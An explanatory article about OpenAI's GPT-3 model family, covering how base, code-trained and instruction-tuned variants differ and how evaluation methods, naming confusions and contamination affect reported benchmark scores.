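# The GPT-3 model family: base, code-trained and instruction-tuned variants, and why evaluation results depend on which one was tested

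## What is GPT-3, and which models have carried its name?

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020 and opened to outside users through an online service the following month. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the kind of neural network that most modern language models use. Over the next three years, OpenAI offered more than a dozen models that researchers called "GPT-3" in their papers. These models differed in size, in the text they were trained on and in the further training that OpenAI gave them. A score for "GPT-3" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

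A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. It calculates the probabilities using a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters at once.

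Pretraining first sets a model's parameters. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A model that has had only this training is a base model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model carry out requests instead of just continuing text.

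Jan Leike of OpenAI illustrated the difference in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The base model might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were a line on a random web page. InstructGPT, as OpenAI calls its instruction-tuned models, began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

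A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains the task without any solved examples, while few-shot testing adds a few. For example, a few-shot prompt for translation might give three English sentences with their French versions, then a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. Neither kind of testing changes the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 only through prompts, without fine-tuning it for any task.

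OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. Instead, it offered an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends a prompt and the name of a model, and OpenAI's servers return text. OpenAI dates the first version, the Completions API, to June 2020. Outsiders could test the models but could not copy or inspect them, and a model's name in the API was the only label that tied a published score to that model.

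### The family tree

The four original base models are named alphabetically from smallest to largest: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Most later names add a prefix and a number. The prefix "text-" marks instruction-tuned models, and "code-" marks the Codex models, which OpenAI trained further on source code. (OpenAI reused the name Codex in 2025 for a separate product, a coding agent.) The number counts releases, so models whose names differ only in number can have different base models, as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 do.

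Much of the parentage in the table below comes from a family tree in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which was drawn from OpenAI's own documentation. For the older models, data cutoffs (the month the training text ends) and context lengths (the number of tokens a model can handle at once) come from *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* by Microsoft, which sold access to the same models through its cloud. For the 2023 models, they come from OpenAI's *Models* page as it stood in February 2024.

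FeedME is OpenAI's name for fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-generated answers that human raters scored 7 out of 7. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which OpenAI used to train a model towards answers that people prefer.

| API name | Release | Parent | Further training | Data cutoff | Context (tokens) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
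| ada, babbage, curie | From June 2020 | None | None (base models) | Oct 2019 | 2,049 | OpenAI; sizes inferred |
| davinci | June 2020 | None | None (base model) | Oct 2019 | 2,049 | OpenAI; size inferred at first |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | davinci | Instruction tuning | Unknown | Unknown | Name from OpenAI; date and parent inferred |
| code-cushman-001 | Unknown; Codex beta opened August 2021 | GPT-3 model, drawn under davinci | Source code | Unknown | 2,048 | OpenAI's documentation, as Ye and colleagues drew it |
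| code-davinci-001 | Unknown; Codex beta opened August 2021 | Probably davinci | Source code | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred from the name |
| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 | davinci | FeedME | Probably Oct 2019 | Unknown | OpenAI; date and cutoff inferred |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | A GPT-3 descendant, exact parent unknown | Text and source code | Jun 2021 | 8,001 | OpenAI; link to GPT-3 vague |
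| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | Jun 2021 | 4,097 | OpenAI |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | PPO | Jun 2021 | 4,097 | OpenAI |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | Disputable (see below) | Tuning for chat | Sep 2021 | 4,096 | OpenAI; parent inferred |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | Announced July 2023 | Unknown | None (base models) | Sep 2021 | 16,384 | OpenAI; parent and size unpublished |
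| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Announced July 2023 | Unknown | Similar to text-davinci-003 | Sep 2021 | 4,096 | OpenAI; parent unpublished |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. The two dates for early instruction-tuned models come from *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), where OpenAI announced on 27 January 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, and added in a footnote that it had deployed an earlier version in January 2021. OpenAI did not give the models' API names, but we can reasonably infer that the earlier version was davinci-instruct-beta and the new default was text-davinci-001, since text-davinci-002 did not yet exist. The cutoff for text-davinci-001 is also inferred. Microsoft's row for it is incomplete, but an OpenAI help article gives October 2019 for its smaller siblings text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001.

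The least documented model is code-davinci-001. Microsoft doesn't list it, but it appears in *The GPT-3 Family*, an outside catalogue of more than fifty models. The count is that high partly because it includes embedding models such as text-similarity-ada-001, which turn text into a list of numbers and don't generate text.

The parent of gpt-3.5-turbo is the entry most open to dispute. Ye and colleagues write that OpenAI built it on text-davinci-003, but they also suspect that it is the smaller of the two because it scores lower on some tasks. If it is smaller, it cannot simply be text-davinci-003 with more training, since training alone does not shrink a network. Its training text also ends three months later than that of text-davinci-003. It could still have learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, or it could descend from a base model that OpenAI never named. The name gpt-3.5-turbo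 also does not refer to a single model. In OpenAI's documentation it was an alias for a dated snapshot, at one time that of 13 June 2023, and OpenAI moved the alias when it updated the model.

OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a "drop-in replacement" for the older instruction-tuned models. Durner's *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement* warned developers that the replacement might not be quite that simple. OpenAI's newer models split text into tokens differently from text-davinci-003, so programs that counted or selected tokens might need changing.

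### How outsiders worked out the sizes

The 2020 paper describes eight models of different sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. The API offered four models, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The names did not indicate their sizes, and OpenAI did not explain which model was which. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, worked this out by running the four through standard benchmarks with its own testing software and matching each to the model in the paper with the closest scores.

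The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the benchmarks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the sensible ending to a short description.

| API model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Closest model in the 2020 paper | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 51.6 | 43.4 | 350 million | 54.3 | 43.6 |
| babbage | 62.4 | 54.5 | 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 54.7 |
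| curie | 68.5 | 68.5 | 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| davinci | 74.8 | 78.1 | 175 billion | 76.2 | 78.9 |

The match is close but not exact. EleutherAI attributed the differences to small variations in how the two teams implemented the tests, and to changes that OpenAI was probably making to its models continually. The LAMBADA column supports the first explanation, since all four API models score 1.2 to 2.7 points below their counterparts there. The identification of davinci is hard to doubt, because the next model down in the paper, with 13 billion parameters, scored only 70.9 on HellaSwag. The identification of curie is a little less certain, because its score of 68.5 lies between the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 67.4 and the 13-billion-parameter model's 70.9. EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive but not "ironclad".

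OpenAI later came close to confirming the result. Its "Model index for researchers", a documentation page from late 2022, paired davinci with the paper's 175-billion-parameter model, curie with the 6.7-billion one and babbage with one of about one billion, but left out ada. It called the API models only the "most proximate" to those in the paper, so the matches may not be exact. A user copied the pairings into a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, because a research paper had given 13 billion for curie, 6.7 billion for babbage and 2.7 billion for ada. In the 2020 paper's list of model sizes, those figures are one size too high for curie, two for babbage and three for ada.

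Benchmark scores can indicate a model's size only if the models being compared were trained on the same data with the same methods. A high score for text-davinci-002 could come from newer data, training on source code or instruction tuning as easily as from more parameters.

### How the name GPT-3.5 became public

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 on 15 March 2022, according to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* presented them as the latest versions of "GPT-3 and Codex" and focused on their new ability to edit text and insert it into the middle of a document. Users had good reason to think text-davinci-002 was an improved version of text-davinci-001.

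The model index, the first public document to use the name GPT-3.5, listed text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned version of code-davinci-002, the base model of a new series. For about eight months, researchers had been testing a model with a different base from the one they named in their papers. Anyone who had compared davinci with text-davinci-002 to measure the effect of instruction tuning had also changed the pretraining data and the amount of source code. There was a clue in the published specifications, where the data cutoff moved from October 2019 for davinci to June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and the context length doubled. Those changes fit a new base model better than a new round of tuning.

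text-davinci-003 was labelled both "GPT-3" and "GPT-3.5" from its first day. When OpenAI announced it on 28 November 2022, VentureBeat (2022) described it in one sentence as a new model "in the GPT-3 family" and as part of what OpenAI called the "GPT-3.5 series". Many papers from 2023 still used the name "GPT-3".

The index also did not settle how the two series are related. Ye and colleagues joined GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with a dashed line in their family tree because OpenAI's documentation did not explain how the training of the two differed. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) had already tried to fill that gap from outside OpenAI. Their essay of 11 December 2022 traced the abilities of the GPT-3.5 models to likely sources in their training, and they offered it as a roadmap for researchers who wanted to reproduce the models. OpenAI later took the index down, but an archived copy survives, as do accounts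 from researchers who used it while it was online.

### Three models called davinci-002, more or less

Three different models have API names ending in "davinci-002". Code-davinci-002, released in March 2022, is the base model of the GPT-3.5 series. Its pretraining data included a great deal of source code, and it had no instruction tuning. OpenAI made text-davinci-002, released the same month, by instruction-tuning code-davinci-002. Davinci-002, without a prefix, was released more than a year later and has no documented connection to either.

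OpenAI announced davinci-002 in July 2023 to replace the original curie and davinci, which it was about to retire. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes it as a base model without instruction tuning, and Microsoft's *davinci-002* calls it "smaller, faster". Neither company gives a parameter count. Compared with the 175-billion-parameter davinci, it has newer training data, eight times the context length and, if Microsoft's description is right, fewer parameters, though its name suggests a second edition of the same model. OpenAI also said that from 4 January 2024 it would automatically switch programs using davinci to davinci-002, so a researcher who reran an unchanged davinci script after that date would have tested a different model.

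People were already using the name "davinci-002" before OpenAI gave it to a model. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat in November 2022, the data-labelling company Scale used "davinci-002" and "davinci-003" for the instruction-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Academic authors also dropped the prefix. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) tested whether language models can keep track of what a person in a story wrongly believes, for instance about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". He reports in the abstract that "davinci-002" solved 70 percent of 40 such tasks, but in the body of the paper he attributes the same result to text-davinci-002.

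When Kosinski first posted the paper in February 2023, the shorthand "davinci-002" caused no confusion because no other model had that name. Since July 2023, the name has referred to a different model, a base model with no instruction tuning. Someone who copied the name from the abstract into the API would have tested that model, and a lower score would have looked like a failure to replicate.

Kosinski's label for the earliest GPT-3 model is more misleading. In the abstract, he credits "the first version of GPT-3 ('davinci-001')", which he dates to May 2020, with solving about 40 percent of the tasks, and in the body he gives its full name as text-davinci-001. But the GPT-3 of May 2020 was the base model, and text-davinci-001 is an instruction-tuned model that OpenAI later made from it using FeedME. A reader of the abstract would therefore wrongly conclude that the original GPT-3 performed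 like a child of three and a half. He also dates "davinci-002" to January 2022, which is two months too early. The November 2024 revision, retitled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, still uses "GPT-3-davinci-003", which was never an API name.

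## How was davinci trained, and how does a base model behave in a test?

OpenAI trained davinci to do one thing, which was to predict the next token of a text. Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a text of N tokens, the standard form of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The lower this probability, the more the token adds to the loss.

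For example, if each word in "The dog barked loudly" counts as one token and prediction starts after "The", a model might give "dog" a probability of 0.02, "barked" 0.10 and "loudly" 0.20 (the numbers are made up). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.9, 2.3 and 1.6, and the loss is their average, 2.6. If training raises the probability of "barked" to 0.20, its negative logarithm falls to 1.6 and the loss falls to 2.4.

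Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. A loss of 2.6 gives a perplexity of about 14, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text from before the modern internet, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a perplexity of 20.5 for the largest GPT-3 model. The best earlier result without training on that collection was 35.8.

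The loss weights every token equally, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation. Predicting "the" counts as much as predicting the word that answers a question, and nothing in the loss rewards a true answer or a completed request. When davinci answers a question, it does so because an answer is a likely continuation of the prompt.

### The training text

OpenAI drew the training text from five sources.

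| Source | Share of training text | Passes over the source | Tokens available (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages), filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2 (web pages collected by following links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. One of the figures in the WebText2 row is probably wrong, because 22 percent of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes over 19 billion.

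OpenAI weighted the sources by its judgement of their quality rather than by their size. Common Crawl held 82 percent of the available tokens but supplied only 60 percent of the training text, and training covered less than half of its tokens. The model processed Wikipedia more than three times. OpenAI had already cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, using a classifier that picked out pages resembling its curated sources. The training text was 93 percent English by word count. None of the five sources was a collection of source code, though some web pages contain code.

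OpenAI trained eight models on this mixture, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each processed 300 billion tokens, so differences between their scores mostly reflect size.

### Comparing probabilities or reading the answer

A tester can score a base model in two ways. The first is to compare the probabilities of candidate answers. The tester puts the question in the prompt, adds each candidate in turn and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate's tokens. The candidate with the highest product counts as the model's answer, even if the model would never have generated it on its own.

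This method has a problem with length. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose. To correct for that, the tester can take the average log probability per token, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here is a made-up example for the question "Where does a letter go after the postman empties the box?", again with one token per word:

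| Candidate | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the sorting office | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.26 |

The same model's scores favour home by almost three to one without normalisation, and the sorting office by five to one with it.

Normalising by length has a bias of its own. "Office" is a likely word after "sorting" whatever the question was, and its 0.9 pulls the average up without being evidence about letters. Brown and colleagues used a different correction on three multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. They divided the probability of a candidate after the question by its probability after a bare cue:

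$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{candidate} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{candidate} \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

If "office" has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, the two values cancel out. They chose this rule for those three benchmarks because it raised the scores on development data, and they used the per-token average on most other multiple-choice tasks. Anyone who repeats the tests using one rule for every task should expect different scores from the same model.

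The second way is to let the model write and then find the answer in the text. Brown and colleagues did this for translation and for questions without a list of options. They used beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once (four in their case) and picks the one that scores best overall. They compared the text with a reference answer by exact match or word overlap.

When a model has to write out its answer, the text may contain no recognisable answer. The tester then has to decide whether to count the response as wrong, drop it or change the prompt. This problem doesn't arise when the tester instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

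### What solved examples added

Brown and colleagues ran most of their tests with no solved examples, with one, and with as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100. When a benchmark had separate development data, they used it to find the best number of examples for the final test. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

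| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions, written answers) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

The WebQuestions score almost tripled. A few dozen examples can hardly have taught the model the facts to answer the other questions, so its parameters must already have held much of that knowledge. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the training text.

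LAMBADA shows the effect of format more directly. The right answer is always the last word of a sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so the model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. In the few-shot test, Brown and colleagues rewrote each passage with a blank at the end, and the examples showed that exactly one word belonged there. A single example wasn't enough to establish the pattern and lowered the score. The new format also lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so a prompt that helps one model can hurt another.

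On ARC Challenge, including examples in the prompt made almost no difference. The scoring method may be part of the reason, since the tester supplied the options and compared their probabilities, which left the model no answer format to learn. It can't be the only reason, because OpenBookQA is scored the same way and its score rose from 57.6 to 65.4 with examples.

### Had the model already seen the questions?

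Training text from the web may contain benchmark questions. OpenAI tried to remove this overlap before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated its effect. They marked a test question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13, with any training document, and then scored the model again on only the clean questions.

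In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions were potentially contaminated, but removing those questions barely changed most scores. LAMBADA had a lot of real overlap with the training text, yet its few-shot score was 86.0 on the clean questions and 86.4 on all of them. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the score fell from 82.3 on all questions to 79.3 on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the researchers suspect that the overlapping questions were simply easier. On Winograd, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the score fell from 88.6 to 86.2, and the researchers found 132 of the 273 puzzles in the training text in a different format. They marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk and left out several language-modelling benchmarks that the training text contained almost completely.

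The check could undercount or overcount the test questions that davinci had seen in training. It looked for identical runs of words, so it would miss a reworded question. It also counted overlaps with the whole filtered Common Crawl, though the model trained on only about 40 percent of those documents. Some clean subsets were tiny. QuAC, a set of questions asked in dialogue, had 38 clean questions out of 7,353, and the model scored ten points higher on them. Still, scores barely changed on so many benchmarks that memorised answers are unlikely to explain davinci's results in general. The check doesn't cover the variants that OpenAI later trained on newer text.

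### What happened when the word "Answer" was missing

The 2020 tests used prompts that suited a base model. In 2023, Ye and colleagues compared six variants and also tested davinci with prompts that gave it less guidance. They had the model generate answers to 100 questions from each dataset and recorded how many outputs they could score. Their normal zero-shot prompts described the task and ended with a cue such as "Answer:". They then removed that cue on eight datasets.

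| Dataset | Task | Scorable with cue (%) | Scorable without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 100 | 0 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 86 | 0 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 100 | 33 |
| SemEval laptops | Opinion of a product's feature | 87 | 13 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 59 |
| MNLI, matched | Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 71 |
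| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 94 | 95 |
| SemEval restaurants | Opinion of a restaurant's feature | 13 | 14 |

The share fell on six of the eight datasets, reaching zero on two of them. Oddly, davinci mostly failed on the restaurant reviews even with the cue, although the prompts had the same wording as those for laptops. Ye and colleagues conclude that davinci lacks "instruction comprehension" and that a model must be trained on instructions to handle such tasks.

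The training objective suggests a less drastic interpretation. As with the request about the Moon landing, a base model continues the text as a web page might, here perhaps with another exercise or a comment. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", an answer is by far the most likely continuation. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports the same behaviour in OPT-175B, Meta's open model of GPT-3's size. Given a plain instruction, the model tended to write a dialogue that opened with the instruction, without carrying it out.

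Ye and colleagues' other experiment helps show whether the model lacks the ability or only fails to give its answer in the expected format. They kept the cue and added three solved examples. They counted every unscorable output as wrong, so the table gives both the share of outputs that could be scored and the final score.

| Dataset | Task | Scorable, 0 → 3 examples (%) | Score, 0 → 3 examples |
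|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | Label each word's part of speech | 0 → 90 | 0 → 47.1 |
| ACE 2005 | Find names of people, places and so on | 2 → 100 | 1.4 → 33.0 |
| SemEval restaurants | Opinion of a restaurant's feature | 13 → 100 | 10 → 99 |
| OntoNotes v5 | Find names, with 18 categories | 5 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| TACRED | Name the relation between two things | 15 → 100 | 2 → 8 |
| MNLI, matched | Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 → 100 | 30 → 34 |
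| WSC273 | What does a pronoun refer to? | 100 → 100 | 50 → 50 |

On the restaurant reviews, davinci's problem was almost purely one of format. Its score rose from 10 to 99 percent with three examples, which are too few to teach anyone to recognise opinions. Even without examples, 10 of its 13 scorable answers were right. Much the same holds for the tagging tasks, which require a long answer in an exact layout. A person who had never seen the layout would fail too. Brown and colleagues make this point about zero-shot tests in general, which they say are in some cases "unfairly hard".

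In the last two rows, davinci gave a scorable answer every time, but its scores were no better than guessing, which would give about 33 on MNLI's three labels and 50 on WSC273's two options. Ye and colleagues still count both among the datasets on which davinci did well zero-shot. Three examples did not improve the score on WSC273's pronoun puzzles and improved it very little on MNLI's inference task. On OntoNotes, examples fixed the format completely, but the score stayed at zero.

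A model can score at chance on a test and still have the ability being tested. On RTE, a two-way inference benchmark, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent when Brown and colleagues gave it 32 examples and compared the probabilities of the options. On the hardest round of ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to defeat language models, it scored about 40 percent, where guessing would get 33. On the pronoun puzzles, it scored 88.3 percent zero-shot in 2020, when the testers put each candidate into the sentence in place of the pronoun and compared how well the rest of the sentence followed. Some of the puzzles had been in the training text, but in the few-shot test the model still scored 86.2 percent on those that hadn't. A model that scores 86 percent in one test and 50 in another, on puzzles from the same set, has an ability that the second test didn't measure.

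The scores on MRPC, the sentence-comparison task, suggest one way this can happen. Davinci gave scorable answers to all 100 pairs in both conditions, and its score rose from 32 to 68. The two scores add up to 100, as they would if davinci had given one answer to every pair at first and the other answer to every pair after the examples. This is a guess from the totals, but if it's right, the examples more than doubled the score without making davinci any better at comparing sentences.

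Whether a format failure should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test. It is reasonable to count one when testing whether a user can type a request and get a usable reply, since instruction tuning was meant to fix such failures. A test of what a model learned in pretraining should put examples in the prompt or compare the probabilities of candidate answers, and should report the share of unscorable answers separately from the errors.

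### Meta's attempt to get the same scores

Zhang and colleagues built OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3. To compare the two, they tried to re-implement the 2020 paper's tests, using its prompts and 16 of its tasks. On ten tasks, the zero-shot scores of the two model families roughly matched. On MultiRC, a reading test, OPT scored below the published GPT-3 results. They then ran davinci through OpenAI's API in their own test setup and couldn't reproduce the published GPT-3 scores. They report a failed rerun like this only for MultiRC.

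They attributed the failure to differences in evaluation method, and suspected that their one-shot and few-shot setups also differed from OpenAI's. They don't identify the difference, but MultiRC can be scored in more than one way. Each question has several candidate answers, any number of which can be right. A tester can give credit for each candidate the model judges correctly, or only for questions on which it judges every candidate correctly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a few-shot "accuracy" of 30.5 on the test set in its main results and 74.2 on the development set in its contamination check. The datasets differ, but a 44-point gap almost certainly comes from different scoring methods. Someone trying to reproduce one figure with the other scoring method would fail even with the identical model.

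Zhang and colleagues found another reason for doubt in WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They note in a footnote that the 2020 paper reports an accuracy of 0 percent on it, although the task has only two possible answers. Guessing would get about half the questions right, and a model that was always wrong would score 100 percent if its answers were swapped. A fault in the answer format or the scoring is the more likely cause. With 32 examples the model scored 49.4 percent, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues left both MultiRC and WiC out of their averages.

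"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" reports that davinci did worse than OPT-175B at recognising racist and sexist statements in every setup. It offers two possible explanations: OpenAI might have added safety controls to the API, so that the davinci there was no longer the model of the 2020 paper, or OPT might have benefited from the unmoderated social media posts in its training text. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful statements a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

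| Setup | davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, yes or no | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One-shot, yes or no | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Few-shot, yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Few-shot, yes, no or neither | 0.672 | 0.812 |

Safety controls are a poor explanation for the largest gap. They should have affected all four setups, but davinci's score fell sharply in only one and recovered when the prompt allowed a third answer. EleutherAI's earlier test, in which davinci came within 1.5 points of the published scores on LAMBADA and HellaSwag, is also evidence against a large change to the model. A prompt poorly suited to davinci would explain the 0.354 more simply.

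## What did training on code add?

The training text of the original GPT-3 models included no collection of source code, but OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3 could still write simple Python programs from a description. They expected a GPT model trained further on code to do much better. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using models of up to 12 billion parameters that they called Codex.

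In May 2020, OpenAI researchers collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They removed files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. They then trained the GPT models on 100 billion tokens of this code. For the largest model, this took about as much computation as its original pretraining.

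Chen and colleagues also changed how the models split text into tokens, adding tokens that each stand for a run of spaces of a certain length. Python programs contain many such runs because they use indentation to show which lines belong together, and GPT-3's tokens represented them inefficiently. With the new tokens, the same code took about 30 percent fewer tokens, so more of it fit into the model's context.

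Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than models trained on code from scratch, although the models that started from GPT-3 got there faster. They had expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, because the tests describe each program in English. They suggest that the code dataset may have been so large that starting from GPT-3 made no difference to final performance. They kept GPT-3 as the starting point to save time.

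### Scoring programs by running them

Programmers can solve the same problem correctly in many ways, so comparing a model's code with a reference solution is a poor test. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a measure of overlapping words, and found that correct and incorrect programs often got similar scores. So they ran each program and counted it as correct if it passed a set of automatic checks called unit tests.

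"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The problems were written by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each prompt gives the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The largest Codex model solves an easy problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, in 90 percent of attempts. It solves a much harder one, undoing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three, in 0.5 percent of attempts.

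Codex was still a base model, so after finishing the function it went on to write another, as if continuing a Python file. The testers cut off the output at the first sign of new material, such as a line that begins another function.

The score is called pass@k. It is the probability that at least one of k programs written for a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, the tester generates n programs for each problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass:

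$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 are correct. There are 252 ways to pick 5 of the 10, and 21 of those use only the 7 wrong programs. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

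Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and reported pass@k for values of k up to 100. They rejected a simpler method, which would use the success rate of 0.3 to calculate pass@5 as 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, because its estimates are too low on average.

| Model | Parameters | One sample (% solved) | 100 samples (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 billion | 0 | Near 0 for smaller GPT-3 models |
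| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7 | 77.5 |

The model behind the statement "GPT-3 solves 0%" in the paper's abstract had 12 billion parameters, less than a tenth of davinci's size, though readers could easily take it to be davinci. The result shows what code training added at 12 billion parameters, but not how davinci would have scored.

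At 12 billion parameters, training on code makes a very large difference. Even a Codex model with a thousandth as many parameters solved more problems than the GPT-3 model of that size. Results from GPT-J, an open model from outside OpenAI, suggest that a fairly small amount of code helps a lot. Only 8 percent of its training data came from GitHub, but it scored almost as well as the 300-million-parameter Codex.

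Chen and colleagues made Codex-S by fine-tuning Codex on more programming problems. They started with about 50,000, taking 10,000 from programming contests and job-interview websites and the rest from functions in open-source projects. They then had Codex try each problem 100 times and dropped the ones it never solved. They put the training problems into the same format as HumanEval, so some of Codex-S's improvement over Codex may come from practice with the format.

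The figures also vary within the paper. For 100 samples from Codex, the abstract gives 70.2 percent and the results table gives 72.3. For one sample from Codex-S, the paper gives 37.7 percent in one place and 32.2 in another. The second difference may come from temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A low temperature works best for a single attempt, and a higher one works best for 100 because the attempts are more varied.

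A score for 100 samples also depends on having tests to find the correct program, and a user without tests has to choose one some other way. When Chen and colleagues chose the Codex-S program with the highest average log probability per token, they solved 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 77.5 percent when they used the unit tests to choose. Choosing by total log probability, without correcting for length, could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

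Models trained on code still had the basic objective of predicting the next token. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs in the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The effect grew with model size. The drop in quality makes sense for a base model, since buggy code is often followed by more buggy code.

*OpenCoder* (2024) describes HumanEval+, a later version of HumanEval that adds more difficult tests and corrects mistakes in the reference solutions. A program can pass the original tests and fail the new ones, so the same model can score differently on the two versions.

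### The published Codex and the Codex people used

Most researchers later used the name Codex for a different model from the 12-billion-parameter one in the paper. Chen and colleagues describe their models as early ones whose "descendants" ran in OpenAI's API and in GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

When OpenAI opened its API to Codex users on 10 August 2021, it announced an "improved version" of Codex. The training data of the published models contained hundreds of millions of lines of Python. OpenAI said the new version had learned from natural language and billions of lines of public source code, and could work in more than a dozen programming languages. The published models and the API version therefore already differed before OpenAI released code-davinci-002.

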